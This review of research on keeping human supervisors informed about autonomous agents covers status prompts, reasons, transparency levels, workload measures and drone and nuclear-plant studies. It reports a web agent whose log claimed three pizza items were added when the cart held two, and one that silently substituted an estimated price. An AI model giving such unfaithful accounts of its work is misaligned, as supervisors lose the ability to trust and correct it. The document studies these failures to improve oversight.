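# Live summaries and after-action explanations for human supervisors of autonomous agents

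## Supervisors, agents and the information that passes between them

An autonomous agent is a software or robotic system that plans and acts over several steps without waiting for an instruction at each one. Some agents search websites, write code, steer vehicles or carry a squad's supplies. An agent's supervisor is the person who sets its task, may watch or stop it, and judges the result. This person is called an "operator" in older research and usually a "user" in studies of web agents. Supervisors learn much of what they know about an agent's work from messages, displays and records. For several decades, researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have tested which of these help people understand a machine and catch its mistakes.

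A run is a single attempt at a task, from instruction to final result. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) observed twelve employees of a large technology firm using Magentic-UI, a research prototype that operates a web browser on a person's behalf. One task was to work out how much a family of two adults and two children, aged five and two, would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets if they went four times a year. Ten of the twelve completed runs ended in a wrong answer. The most common fault, which occurred in six runs, was that the agent could not find the youth price and used an estimate. Three of those six participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct figure, and the other three did not know that their answer relied on a guess. These results cover one prototype and one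 awkward question, and newer agents may do better.

Suppose the interface had reported that the agent failed to find the price (the wording of these examples is invented). A status prompt, a short live message about what has happened or is happening, might read: "Youth price not found. Using an estimate." A reason explains why the agent did something by linking causes, goals and actions: "The total for four visits needs a youth price and the site shows none, so the agent is estimating one." An after-action explanation comes after the action and covers what the agent did and why: "The saving is the cost of four daily visits minus the cost of the passes. It uses non-resident rates and an estimated youth price, because the site showed no youth price."

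The supervisor sees the status prompt while they can still look up the price, but they have to work out for themselves why the price matters. The after-action explanation shows the guess alongside everything that depends on it, but by then the family may have bought the passes. A status prompt can also be accurate and still leave out the estimate, as "Calculating the cost of four visits" would at that moment.

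Most current systems also keep a trace, a longer record of the run that a person can inspect. It includes the plan, the actions, the stated reasoning, summaries and screenshots. People can use it in an after-action review, a structured discussion or procedure that compares what people intended with what happened, and why. A trace can be wrong. When another of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants ordered a pizza with extras, the log listed three items as added to the cart. The participant believed it, but the cart held two. The log lacked faithfulness, the degree to which an agent's account matches what the agent did and why. The participant's belief in the log is an example of overreliance, which means accepting an agent's output or action when it is wrong.

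### Supervisory control

Engineers use the term supervisory control when a person directs a machine that handles the details itself. Sheridan's *Automation* divides the person's role into planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing problems, intervening and learning from experience. For someone supervising a web agent, these reduce to delegating, monitoring, intervening and learning from the outcome, each of which requires different information.

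To delegate well, the supervisor needs to know what the agent can do and how it has interpreted the instruction. Magentic-UI displays its plan for editing before it starts, and a question at that stage about where the family lives would have settled which prices applied. Monitoring requires less information, only the current step and any departure from the plan. Intervening requires much more, because a person has to find and define a problem before correcting it. Participants who came back to a run wanted to return to the faulty step, change it and let the agent continue from there, which is possible only if the record shows which step was faulty. To learn from a run, the supervisor needs to know whether the result was right and which choice made it so. Several participants expected to find out through repeated trials what the system could do, and then to focus their checking where it tended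 to fail.

Bainbridge (1983) saw the difficulty in earlier automated systems. Automation leaves the operator to monitor the machine and, when it goes wrong, to take over or call someone more experienced. She warned that designers may give little thought to supporting either task. Diagnosing a fault takes cognitive skill, and a display that is adequate for monitoring may provide no information that helps with diagnosis.

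### Situation awareness and transparency

The usual account of what a supervisor needs to have in mind is the engineer Mica Endsley's model of situation awareness. The model has three levels: perceiving the relevant elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean together, and projecting what will happen next. Each level builds on the one before, so nobody can anticipate events without first perceiving the present. In *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*, Endsley (1995) identifies attention and working memory as critical limits on how much situation awareness a person can acquire.

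Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, used the situation awareness model to ask what an agent's display must supply. They define transparency as how far an interface lets an operator understand the agent's intent, performance, future plans and reasoning. Some engineers use the word in the opposite sense, for a machine that the operator stops noticing, such as a good remote-controlled arm. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, call this "seeing-through" transparency and distinguish it from "seeing-into" transparency, where the machine's workings become visible. Research on supervision needs the "seeing-into" sense.

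Chen and colleagues' model has three levels to match Endsley's. Applied to the aquarium run, they look like this:

| Level | In the supervisor's mind (Endsley) | On the display (Chen and colleagues) | In the aquarium run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Perception of what is going on | The agent's current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions | The agent is adding up four daily visits, and the youth price in the sum is an estimate |
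| 2 | Comprehension of what it means | The agent's reasoning, and the constraints it takes into account | It found no youth price and needs one for the total; it treats the family as non-residents |
| 3 | Projection of what comes next | Predicted outcomes, the likelihood of success or failure, and uncertainty | It will give a single figure for the saving, which will be off if the estimate is off or the family visits on dearer days |

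The two middle columns describe different things, since awareness belongs to a person and transparency to a display. A screen can show everything in the table while the supervisor, busy elsewhere, knows none of it. Endsley's levels are cumulative, whereas Chen and colleagues treat theirs as separate kinds of information, any of which a designer may leave out. A supervisor short of time, for example, may need only the proposed action and its likely result. Chen and colleagues also do not expect trust to rise with transparency. A display that shows an agent to be unreliable should lower trust, and the aim is for supervisors to accept the agent's work when it is right and override it when it is wrong.

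Uncertainty does not fit neatly into the scheme. In the model, it belongs to projection, as doubt about the future, but the guessed youth price was a doubt about a present input. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes a similar case in a display for a simulated robot that carries supplies for soldiers. The designers showed uncertainty as auras around the symbols for what the robot perceived in its surroundings, which is level 1 information. Van de Merwe and colleagues report that an earlier review found that studies differ over which information belongs to which level. Two experiments on "level 3 transparency" may therefore have displayed different information, which matters when their results disagree.

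### How experiments measure the effects

Researchers usually measure workload, the mental effort a task demands, by self-report. In the NASA Task Load Index, people rate a task on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and performance. In the full version, they also compare the scales in all fifteen possible pairs and choose the one in each pair that contributed more to their workload. A scale's weight is the number of times they choose it, and the overall score is the sum of each rating times its weight, divided by fifteen. For example, a supervisor who chooses mental demand in all five of its pairs gives it a third of the total weight.

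In *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) used the index in a simulation where people supervised a convoy of three vehicles while an agent called RoboLeader suggested route changes. Participants filled it in after three missions. Because the score covers the whole session, it cannot identify a hard half-minute. It also cannot separate the effort of reading RoboLeader's messages from the effort of watching the camera feeds for threats, which participants were doing at the same time. Self-ratings can also miss differences in workload that eye tracking detects, as Wright and colleagues report happened in an earlier RoboLeader study. Eye measures can be ambiguous too, since pupils widen with mental effort but also respond to lighting, and a long fixation can indicate deep thought or daydreaming.

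The nine-point mental-effort scale is quicker. A person rates their effort with a single number, from "very, very low" to "very, very high." Experimenters can use it after every short clip or message. The scale doesn't show what the effort was spent on, and a low rating can mean either that the message was easy or that the person ignored it.

Recall is what a supervisor can correctly report about events afterwards. Robertson, Kokkinakis and Hook (2021) tested it in *Wait, But Why?* with explanations of play in a strategy game. Recall questions are easy to ask and have right answers, and they test memory that anyone who must later account for an agent's conduct will need. They are a weaker test of judgement. A supervisor may remember that the agent estimated the youth price without seeing that the estimate spoils the answer. Another may catch an error, fix it and forget it within the hour.

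Experimenters can pause a task to find out what people know while doing it. In *Measurement of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*, Endsley examined a technique that briefly freezes a simulation while operators answer questions about its state, and reported from two studies that the freezes did not intrude on normal behaviour. The method only works if the experimenter can pause the task. Wright and colleagues asked their questions while the convoy kept moving, disguising them as requests from headquarters. They asked eighteen per mission, six for each of Endsley's levels. Such questions fit the task more naturally but compete with it for attention. Either method can alert people to things they would otherwise have ignored.

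The questions also vary in subject. In the supply-robot experiment, they were about the robot, including the reasoning behind its actions. In the convoy study, the level 2 questions were about the participants' own choices and the events that should have shaped them. Both sets of questions produce a "level 2" score, but a display could easily raise one score without raising the other. Green, Armstrong and Mantua (2023) find in *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* that there is no single standardised method or metric, even for testing systems that must meet a situation awareness requirement.

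Error detection is closest to the purpose of supervision. RoboLeader made eighteen suggestions over three missions, and six were wrong. Wright and colleagues counted how many wrong suggestions each person accepted and how many right ones they refused. Both counts are needed because someone who refuses every suggestion will catch every error. They also timed the decisions, on the theory that quick acceptance suggests complacency and slow acceptance an honest mistake. Chen and colleagues list another outcome, in which the supervisor overrides a wrong suggestion but adjusts it wrongly. The three people who spotted the estimated youth price but still had no correct total roughly fit this outcome.

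Two weaknesses remain. An agent that errs one time in three gives people good reason to stay alert, but van de Merwe and colleagues describe an "automation conundrum" in which supervisors become less likely to notice critical information as the machine becomes more reliable. Experiments with frequent errors therefore probably overstate how often supervisors would detect the errors of an agent that seldom fails. The measure also assumes that there is a right answer. The aquarium's prices changed from day to day, and the three participants who noticed each wanted a different calculation: one using average prices, one using the highest and one using only weekend prices.

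### The cost of reading about an agent

People delegate to save attention, but every report about the agent takes up some of it. Of the twelve participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study, eight wanted to leave the agent running, do something else and come back to check. Nine found its text, screenshots and plans verbose, repetitive or hard to divide into meaningful parts. One run in *HANSEL* (Zhang, 2026) took fourteen steps across six web pages, and Zhang objects that full logs make checking a passive reading task. Delegation saves time only if instructing, watching and checking the agent take less time in total than doing the job oneself, and a small job, such as a calculation about aquarium tickets, leaves little time for all three.

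Chen and colleagues acknowledge that more transparency should increase workload because it gives the supervisor more to read, though an agent that works out the likely result spares the supervisor some of the calculation. Van de Merwe and colleagues argue that well-placed information may reduce total workload, because a supervisor who lacks it has to infer it. The net effect presumably depends on what the display adds and how it is laid out, and researchers have tried to measure it in experiments that vary the level of transparency. Some researchers would move part of the explanation to quieter times, before or after the action.

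What a supervisor notices depends heavily on where they are looking. Only two of the twelve participants noticed that the agent had assumed the family were non-residents of Washington State. Magentic-UI had prompted one of them about it, and the other was watching the screen at the right moment.

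## Brief status prompts or reasons: effects on recall and effort

Magentic-UI's prompt might have helped more if it had also given the agent's reason, and research on explanation gives some support for this. But people who explain fast-moving events for a living seldom give reasons.

The case for giving reasons comes from research on context-aware applications, which act on what they sense of a person's situation. For example, one might find an anniversary in the calendar and issue a reminder. In 2009, Lim, Dey and Avrahami showed more than 200 people examples of such a system at work, with several types of automatically generated explanations, and then tested how well they understood it. People understood the system better and trusted it more when told why it had acted as it did. Their understanding was lower when they were told why it had not done something else, though they still performed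 adequately. In separate research on what people want to know about these applications, Lim and Dey found that "why" was the most common request.

Dodge, Penney and colleagues, in *How the Experts Do It* (2018), looked for the same pattern among professional commentators on StarCraft II, a game in which two players build bases and armies and fight in real time. They transcribed sixteen commentators' remarks on ten tournament games, removed the jokes, and sorted the remaining 1,024 remarks by the question each implicitly answered. Only 27, about 3%, explained why a player had done something, while 595 described what was happening.

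Dodge and colleagues contrast the 3% with a figure of 19% from Lim and Dey, but the 19% is the share of participants who asked for a reason (about 48 of 250), while the 3% is the share of remarks that gave one. At roughly a hundred remarks a game, 3% is still two or three reasons. The count also leaves out causes that a viewer could infer. For example, one pair of commentators noted that soldiers were about to attack a player's workers and that the player needed to bring in some units. Neither remark gives a reason, but anyone who knows the game can tell that the units would defend the workers.

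Dodge and colleagues suggested two explanations for the shortage of reasons. Viewers may know the game well enough not to need them, or they may want reasons but there is too little time for commentators to work them out and for viewers to take them in. Robertson and colleagues later treated these two time limits as separate explanations. The distinction matters for agent design because software that generates its own reasons would solve the problem if commentators are too slow, but would overload viewers further if they cannot absorb reasons while play continues.

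### Questions from people who could pause

If time were the whole difficulty, people who could stop the action should ask for reasons more often. Penney, Dodge and colleagues, in *Toward Foraging for Understanding of StarCraft Agents* (2018), gave ten pairs of players a 16-minute replay that they could pause, slow down and rewind. They told the players, falsely, that one side was an unfinished AI, and asked them to identify the decisions that settled the game. The pairs took between 20 minutes and an hour and asked each other 202 questions aloud. Penney, Dodge and colleagues, in *The Shoutcasters, the Game Enthusiasts, and the AI* (2021), set these questions beside the commentators' answers:

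| Type of question | Share of players' questions | Share of commentators' answers |
|---|---|---|
| What is or was going on | 73% | 44% |
| What could happen | 8% | 28% |
| How to play (rules, tips, strategy) | 4% | 17% |
| How good a move was | 4% | 8% |
| Why a player did something | 7% | 2% |
| Why a player did not do something | 3% | under 1% |

(Some remarks answered several questions, so the commentators' 27 reasons are 3% of remarks but 2% of answers.)

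Even without time pressure, only one question in ten was about a reason. Two talkative pairs asked 140 of the 202 questions, but the other eight pairs also devoted 73% of theirs to what was going on. This was partly because that category was broad enough to cover anything about the state of the game, and 43% of the questions in it simply asked what some object or action was. The players were also asking a partner who had no better access to the supposed AI's thinking than they did. Some questions about reasons were phrased as remarks, as when one player found it "interesting" that the AI had left certain resources alone.

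About half of the "why" questions came after the player saw something unexpected or did not see something they expected. This fits Lim and Dey's finding that people want more reasons when a system behaves unexpectedly. It also suggests that a supervisor needs few reasons while an agent's actions are routine and more when it has just done something odd.

Observers also have the most trouble explaining odd behaviour. Penney and colleagues followed commentators and a professional player as they analysed games by AlphaStar, a StarCraft system from the AI company DeepMind that had beaten professionals. AlphaStar often put more than 20 workers on gathering minerals at a base where human players stop at about 16. The commentators first treated this as a curiosity and settled on possible reasons, such as a higher income and a reserve against raids, only after several games. In another game, AlphaStar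 built a cheap structure inside its opponent's base. One commentator called it about as worthless as anything could be, then decided after eight minutes of analysis that it had been a worthwhile sacrifice. The opponent gave the move no credit. The commentator also warned against rationalising everything, and the warning is justified because a plausible reason for a move may not be the one that produced it.

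An agent built on a language model can write a reason for every step almost instantly, though the reason may not be true. Producing reasons is therefore no longer the bottleneck, but a supervisor may not be able to take them in while the agent keeps working.

### A broadcast with status prompts or reasons

Robertson and colleagues could test this because they prepared all their explanations in advance. They recruited 131 people who played Dota 2, a game in which two teams of five fight over a map, and kept data from 111 of them. Everyone watched the first ten minutes of a championship match, with its spoken commentary, in a video player that had no pause button.

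One group saw only the broadcast. The other two also had a map beside the video, on which a marker appeared for up to a minute at each of twelve events: five deaths, three skirmishes and four other developments. Clicking the marker opened a box with a title, a picture and a short text. One group's texts were status prompts, which summarised the commentary in a sentence or two. The other group's texts were reasons. Robertson and colleagues asked three very highly ranked players to explain each event by linking two or more actions or states of the game. For each event, they used the explanation that had most in common with the other two, without shortening it.

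Afterwards, viewers rated their effort on the nine-point scale and answered seven multiple-choice questions, each with the match's ten players as the options. The averages, with standard deviations in brackets, were:

| Group | Recall (out of 7) | Mental effort (1 to 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcast only | 3.78 (2.16) | 5.10 (1.61) |
| Broadcast and status prompts | 5.03 (1.90) | 5.65 (1.81) |
| Broadcast and reasons | 4.64 (1.69) | 6.20 (1.79) |

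An overall test showed significant differences among the groups in recall (p = 0.019) and effort (p = 0.024). Comparing the groups two at a time, Robertson and colleagues found only two significant differences: viewers with status prompts recalled more than viewers with the broadcast alone, and viewers with reasons reported more effort than those with the broadcast alone. Status prompts and reasons did not differ significantly on either measure.

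The experiment was too small to estimate the difference in recall between reasons and status prompts precisely. If each group had 37 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about half a question in favour of reasons to about one and a quarter questions in favour of status prompts.

Some of the published wording claims more than the tests support. In the abstract on the paper's repository page, Robertson and colleagues write that viewers with status prompts outperformed both other groups. In the paper's own abstract, they claim only an advantage over the broadcast alone, which the tests do support. In the conclusion, they write that reasons lowered performance on the recall task. No test showed this, and viewers with reasons scored higher on average than viewers with no prompts.

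The advantage of status prompts over no prompts is better supported, though its cause is unclear. Skill does not explain it, since the group with status prompts happened to have weaker players on average. The rules for excluding people may have contributed. To be included, all viewers had to name the two teams and say how long the video lasted, but those with prompts also had to have opened at least half of them. This extra rule removed some inattentive people from the two groups with prompts, and the third group had no equivalent rule.

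Repetition may also have helped. The status prompts restated the commentary, so viewers got the same fact twice, while the reasons gave them new information to absorb. Both kinds of text also came with a map marker at the event's location. No group saw markers without text, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the text from the effect of the markers drawing attention to the right place.

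That second effect could be large. In the replay study, most pairs of players considered building a new base a key decision, but only one pair noted all eight. Penney and colleagues traced nine of the misses to distractions, eight of which involved units that were fighting or about to fight. Some pairs missed a new base when the game had only 13 objects. A marker might have been enough to catch their attention, even without an explanation.

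### The time a reason takes to read

Robertson and colleagues' status prompts averaged 21.75 words and their reasons 75.33. They cite an average silent reading speed of 238 words a minute. At that speed, the time for each text is:

- status prompt: 21.75 ÷ 238 × 60 ≈ 5.5 seconds
- reason: 75.33 ÷ 238 × 60 ≈ 19 seconds

A viewer who opened all twelve boxes would therefore spend about 66 seconds reading status prompts, or 11% of the ten-minute clip. With reasons, reading would take about 228 seconds, or 38%.

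Robertson and colleagues note that viewers had time to read either kind of text, because events were 46 seconds apart on average and markers stayed up for a minute. But viewers were also supposed to be watching the match. Someone reading a reason could still hear the commentary, but looked away from the video for 19 seconds. When events were 11 seconds apart, the shortest interval, viewers could read a status prompt and look up again before the next marker appeared, while those given a reason would still be reading it.

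The true figures may be higher, because reading is probably slower with two commentators talking, or lower, because a viewer could stay in the study after opening only six boxes, which would halve the total. Robertson and colleagues recorded how long each box stayed open but do not report the times. If the estimate is roughly right, viewers with reasons may have spent more than a third of the clip looking away from the video, yet they recalled no fewer events than viewers who never had to look away.

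The share of a supervisor's time spent on reasons depends on how often the agent reports. A 19-second reason takes up 41% of the supervisor's time if it comes every 46 seconds, but about 6% if it comes every five minutes. A result from a fast game may therefore apply to someone watching a browser agent click through pages, but much less to someone whose agent reports a few times an hour.

### What the broadcast experiment leaves open

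Every reason in this experiment was longer than every status prompt. The shortest reason had 48 words and the longest status prompt had 26. Robertson and colleagues acknowledge that the difference in length probably contributed to the extra effort. But a reason doesn't need 75 words. The invented reason for estimating the aquarium's youth price has 20 words, fewer than their average status prompt, and takes about five seconds to read. To separate the effects of length and type, an experimenter would also need to test short reasons and long status prompts. Until someone does, the results are as much evidence against long messages as against reasons.

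The recall test also favoured status prompts. Every question asked which player had done something (landed the first attack, scored the first kill, killed a courier), which is the kind of fact a status prompt reports. Robertson and colleagues chose these questions because only one group had read any reasons. That was fair to the other two groups, but it meant the test did not measure what reasons were good for. Lim and colleagues did find a benefit from reasons, but they tested whether people understood a system.

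These viewers were watching human players in a recorded match, with nothing to decide and no way to intervene, whereas a supervisor who reads that an agent has changed its plan has to decide whether to stop it. A bare report of the change gives them little basis for that decision. The viewers also knew the game and could often infer the cause of an event, as the commentators' audience presumably does. Someone supervising an agent in an unfamiliar field could not, and might find a status prompt hard to interpret without a reason.

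Robertson and colleagues expect reasons to be useful when the action slows down and viewers have attention to spare. Their experiment supports only the conclusion that short prompts help informed people remember who did what during a fast sequence of events.

### Several agents reporting at once

The problem is harder for supervisors of several agents, because two agents may need explaining at once. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021) studied this in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, using simulated groups of small drones searching for people. A drone might, for example, fly lower and slower after detecting mist, or start following someone its camera had picked out.

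In an early version of Agrawal and Cleland-Huang's display, a box opened each time a drone responded to an event. It described the drone's action, the reason for it, and the resulting changes in speed and altitude. When 26 students watched recordings of the display, 83% could not understand or check all the simultaneous events. In the revised version, a short label beside the drone's icon paired the event with the response. The full box, which now included frames from the drone's video, opened only when the drone's confidence in its decision fell below a threshold.

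They then tested the revised display on 78 crowd workers with no drone experience and seven people with drone experience. Each crowd worker watched one of five recordings, which were about 90 seconds long, and the experienced viewers watched all five. They report that 109 workers passed the screening, but the exclusions they list would leave 75, not 78. The recording froze after a drone explained itself, and viewers wrote down what they thought was happening.

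Two of the recordings contained the same pair of events: one drone correctly detected a person while another reported mist that was not there. Among crowd workers who saw only the short labels, 64% understood both events and the drones' responses, compared with 48% of those who saw the full boxes. The difference is in the same direction as in the broadcast experiment, but the evidence is weak. The 78 participants were spread over five recordings, an average of about sixteen per recording, so the gap may represent only two or three people. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang report no significance test for it.

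The short labels did not make the task feel easier. Median workload, on an unweighted version of the NASA index without the physical scale, was 86.0 with the labels and 84.5 with the full boxes. It was only 66.0 and 72.5 in the two recordings with a single event, so the number of simultaneous events seems to have mattered more than the amount of text about each. Robertson and colleagues also found no significant difference in effort between short and long texts, although they did find one between long texts and no text. Other experiments have found that added detail does not necessarily raise workload. How strained a supervisor feels may therefore not reliably indicate whether a message is too long.

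The labels also complicate the choice between status prompts and reasons. "Mist detected" and "flying lower and slower" are both status reports, but a viewer who reads them together will take the mist as the cause. The viewer gets most of a reason in a few words, as listeners did from the StarCraft commentators.

#### How many details people reported

Participants correctly reported an average of about four details of the drones' behaviour and surroundings, whether there were one or two events and whether the drones were right or wrong. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang relate this to the limits of working memory, which holds information while people are using it. They cite a classic estimate of five to nine items, attribute their participants' lower figure to the stress of a fast-changing scene, and advise designers to limit explanations to four critical pieces of information.

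A limit of this kind would help explain the broadcast results. With a status prompt, the reader has to remember one event and who was involved. A reason, by Robertson and colleagues' definition, connects at least two actions or states, so the reader has to remember both while new ones occur in the match. With two drones, an event and a response for each already make four items to remember.

The figure of four is an average of what people chose to write about a short video, and people do not write down everything they know. Neither study measured working memory directly, and a supervisor who can look back at a message does not have to remember it. Keeping live explanations short is sensible, but the evidence does not establish four as the right number.

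#### Choosing which explanations to show

When there is room for only a few details, Agrawal and Cleland-Huang recommend ranking explanations by how uncertain the drone's action is and how serious its consequences could be, with anything that might endanger the mission at the top. Operators would then get a fuller explanation when a drone may have found a victim than when it adjusts to the weather. One experienced participant similarly said that the weather alerts did not seem important and could be confusing. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang accept that, under this policy, operators will remain unaware of some of the drones' actions.

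The drawback of brevity is greater when the ranking relies on the drone's own confidence. In the recording with short labels, the drone that reported non-existent mist had high confidence, so the display gave its mistake only the short label meant for safe decisions. Only two of the seven experienced participants detected the error. But viewers of the other recording, who had the full explanation with boxes and video frames, did not do better overall.

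Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that explanations made people more inclined to accept the drones' mistakes. In one recording, a drone misidentified an object as a person and began to track it, and five of the seven experienced participants agreed that a person was there. Crowd workers answered 23% of questions about the situation correctly in that recording, compared with 62.5% in one where a single drone was right. But every version of the display included some explanation, so the study did not measure how many people would have believed the drones without one. For uncertain decisions, Agrawal and Cleland-Huang suggest using the explanation to direct the operator to check the video. They expect this to work better than showing a confidence score, but they did not test it, and it would not have helped with the mist, because the drone registered no uncertainty there.

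## How much detail a live display should carry

A designer who keeps each message short still has to decide how much of the agent's working to show. Experimenters usually study this by building several versions of one display, each adding a layer of information to the one before. Van de Merwe and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants directed several unmanned vehicles with an agent's help. The displays followed the three levels of Chen and colleagues' model. The first showed the agent's plan, the second added its reasons, and the third added predictions and uncertainties.

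### Judging an agent's proposals

In six of the 17 studies that Van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, people judged an agent's proposals. In two of the six, participants defended a base with land, air and sea vehicles, using plans an agent had drawn up from the vehicles' speed, coverage and capabilities. In others, they looked for broken constraints in a drone's mission plan or accepted or rejected advice on keeping aircraft apart. In one, airline pilots on the ground checked where an agent proposed to land diverted flights.

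In three of these studies, people using more transparent displays accepted more of the right proposals and rejected more of the wrong ones. A fourth found no difference. None of the six found a change in workload. Responses were faster in two studies, slower in one and unchanged in another.

Extra detail may add little work here because the participant has to assess the plans anyway, including details such as fuel consumption and search time. The airline pilots checked less for themselves when they had more information. They may have been sensibly saving effort, or the display may have made them complacent.

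Wright and colleagues studied complacency directly in two experiments with RoboLeader, the agent that suggested route changes for a convoy. Its messages came in three versions that gave increasing access to its reasoning, and each participant saw only one. In the first experiment, participants had information about the convoy's current route but not about the route RoboLeader proposed. In the second, they had information about both.

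In the first experiment, access to RoboLeader's reasoning made people less complacent. When ambiguous information was added, people became more complacent, performed worse and judged less accurately how far to trust the agent. A web agent could cause the same problem by adding that a price came from a page last updated in March. The supervisor would have to guess whether the price was still current, and might find it easier to accept the agent's figure.

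In the second experiment, access to the reasoning had little effect on complacency, and differences between individuals mattered more. Wright and colleagues suggest that giving operators more information about their surroundings may offset some of the harm from unhelpful detail about the agent.

The two experiments together suggest that a reason helps most when the supervisor has no other way to check a proposal, but that supervisor is also the least able to tell whether the reason is true. In the aquarium task, a link to the price page beside the agent's figure would have let the family check that figure.

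### What seventeen studies found about workload

Van de Merwe and colleagues searched three databases for experiments published between 2000 and early January 2021. They started with 1,714 records and ended with 17 studies that compared degrees of transparency in safety-critical work, about half of them military. Sorted by what the person had to do, the results were:

| Person's job | Studies | Situation awareness | Workload | Performance |
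|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the agent's proposals | 6 | Measured in one study, where two methods disagreed | No change | Better decisions in three studies, no difference in one |
| Supervise and step in when needed | 5 | Mostly better or unchanged | Lower in three studies, higher in one | Better in three studies, but one of these also found a loss |
| Watch only | 6 | Better in one study, otherwise unchanged | Higher in one study, lower in one, otherwise unchanged | Measured in one study, with no difference |

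Of the 17 studies, two found that transparency raised workload and four found that it lowered workload. The others found no change, did not measure it or did not report the result. No study found a loss of situation awareness. Van de Merwe and colleagues conclude that, with adequate display design, transparency should help people who judge proposals or supervise an agent, without adding to their workload. They do not extend this conclusion to people who only watch.

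The reviewers counted results but could not pool them to estimate the size of any effect, because some studies reported few statistics. The samples ranged from 10 to 176 people, and a study with ten participants could easily miss a moderate rise in workload. Twelve studies used people without expertise in the work, typically students or local residents.

Another limitation is that all 17 experiments made displays more transparent by adding new information to what the less transparent displays already showed. When the fullest display performs best, the cause may be the last layer of information or the combination of all the layers. This design also does not test a display that shows a prediction without the reasoning behind it.

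In one study, the two measures of situation awareness gave different results. With a more transparent display, participants did better on factual questions asked while the task was paused, but they did not rate their own awareness higher. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that such ratings may capture confidence in one's awareness more than awareness itself.

#### Separate displays in a nuclear control room

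The clearest warning about display design comes from three experiments with licensed nuclear operators by Skraaning and Jamieson, reviewed by van de Merwe and colleagues. In the first two, the displays showed what the automation was doing at the level of individual components, for example by showing automatic activity next to the relevant equipment. Operators reported lower workload, responded faster to faults and noticed more deviations in the plant.

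Operators' self-rated situation awareness improved in the second experiment, when the system told them both which equipment had failed and why, but not in the first, when it told them only which equipment had failed.

In the third experiment, an agent ran automation across the whole plant. Two additional displays showed its current step, alerts, planned actions and past activity. Operators' workload and situation awareness did not change, but they detected fewer deviations and checked the plant less often. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that operators could not watch the process and the agent at the same time, and that the separate displays drew their attention away from the plant. The experiment changed the kind of automation as well as the layout, so it cannot prove that the layout caused the decline, but it does show that performance can fall while workload ratings stay the same.

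### A robot that gives reasons

*The influence of interdependence and a transparent or explainable communication style* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2022) compared telling people what a robot was doing with also telling them why. Seventy-two people each worked with a virtual robot called RescueBot on two simulated rescues. Each pair had to search nine areas and deliver eight injured people and animals in a set order. RescueBot was silent for some participants. For others, it reported what it was doing, added its reasons, or adapted its messages to time pressure and to how relevant they were.

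In one task, the person and the robot each had four victims and their own place to deliver them. In the other, they shared all eight, and the robot could not carry critically injured adults by itself, so each one's actions depended much more on the other's.

People trusted and understood RescueBot better when it communicated. Verhagen and colleagues found no evidence that communication, or adding reasons to it, raised workload, but with about 18 people for each communication style, the study could have missed a modest increase. The workload measure did detect an increase from the shared task, but that comparison was more sensitive because every participant did both tasks.

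When the person and robot depended on each other, only the robot that always gave reasons gave people higher situation awareness than the silent one. Reasons also made people rely on RescueBot more, which helps only when the robot is right.

Researchers have also begun to compare a wider range of explanations in other fields. Boyer, Robinson and colleagues (2026) did so with a spaceflight-related task in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Explanation Types in a Spaceflight-Relevant Human-Autonomy Teaming Task*.

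### A mathematical account of understanding and workload

If every detail takes effort to read, a designer needs a way to decide which ones to include. *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Sanneman, Tucker and Shah, 2023) proposes using the information bottleneck, a method for compressing data while keeping what is needed to predict something else.

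They apply it to explanations of a reward function, the rule that scores the situations an agent might reach and so determines what it tries to do. An explanation simplifies the rule by putting situations into groups. The method looks for the groups that maximise

I(Y;Z) − β I(X;Z)

The terms are:

- **X**: the features on which the reward depends, such as a location.
- **Y**: the reward itself.
- **Z**: the simplified version of X that the person receives.
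- **I(Y;Z)**: informativeness, or how many bits of information about the reward survive in the explanation. One bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely.
- **I(X;Z)**: complexity, or how many bits about the original features the explanation carries.
- **β**: the penalty for each bit of complexity. A higher value favours simpler explanations.

Suppose a delivery agent chooses among four equally likely routes. It scores A and B at +1, C at 0 and D at −1. The table compares five explanations, with β set at 0.5. The last column gives distortion, the average squared error of the best guess at a route's score from the explanation alone.

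| Explanation | Complexity | Informativeness | Objective | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing distinguishes the routes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.688 |
| A and B are good; C and D are worse | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| A and B are good; C is middling; D is bad | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0 |
| A separate entry for every route | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A and C go north; B and D go south | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.625 |

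For the second explanation, the best guess is +1 for A and B and −0.5 for C and D. The guesses for C and D are each off by 0.5, so the distortion is (0 + 0 + 0.25 + 0.25) ÷ 4 = 0.125.

The third explanation scores highest. Separate entries for A and B add half a bit of complexity and reveal nothing more about the scores. If β were above 1, saying nothing would score highest, because the penalty for each bit would outweigh its benefit. A supervisor with room for only one bit would do best with the second explanation. The last explanation, about north and south, shows that a brief display can still waste the supervisor's attention. It is as simple as the second but has five times the distortion, because it describes something that hardly affects the score.

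Sanneman and colleagues used distortion in their tests because informativeness does not distinguish small errors from large ones. For a route that scores 1, guessing 0.9 is a much smaller error than guessing −1. They suggest setting the highest workload a person can accept, finding the corresponding complexity, and then minimising distortion within that limit.

#### The test with people

Two online experiments tested the idea, each with usable data from 45 people. In one, participants found a path across a grid of 25 squares with different rewards. In the other, they collected coloured samples whose value depended on how much blue they contained. Heat maps explained the rewards using between one and eight groups. Some maps grouped squares by an irrelevant property, such as horizontal position, so that complexity and distortion could vary separately.

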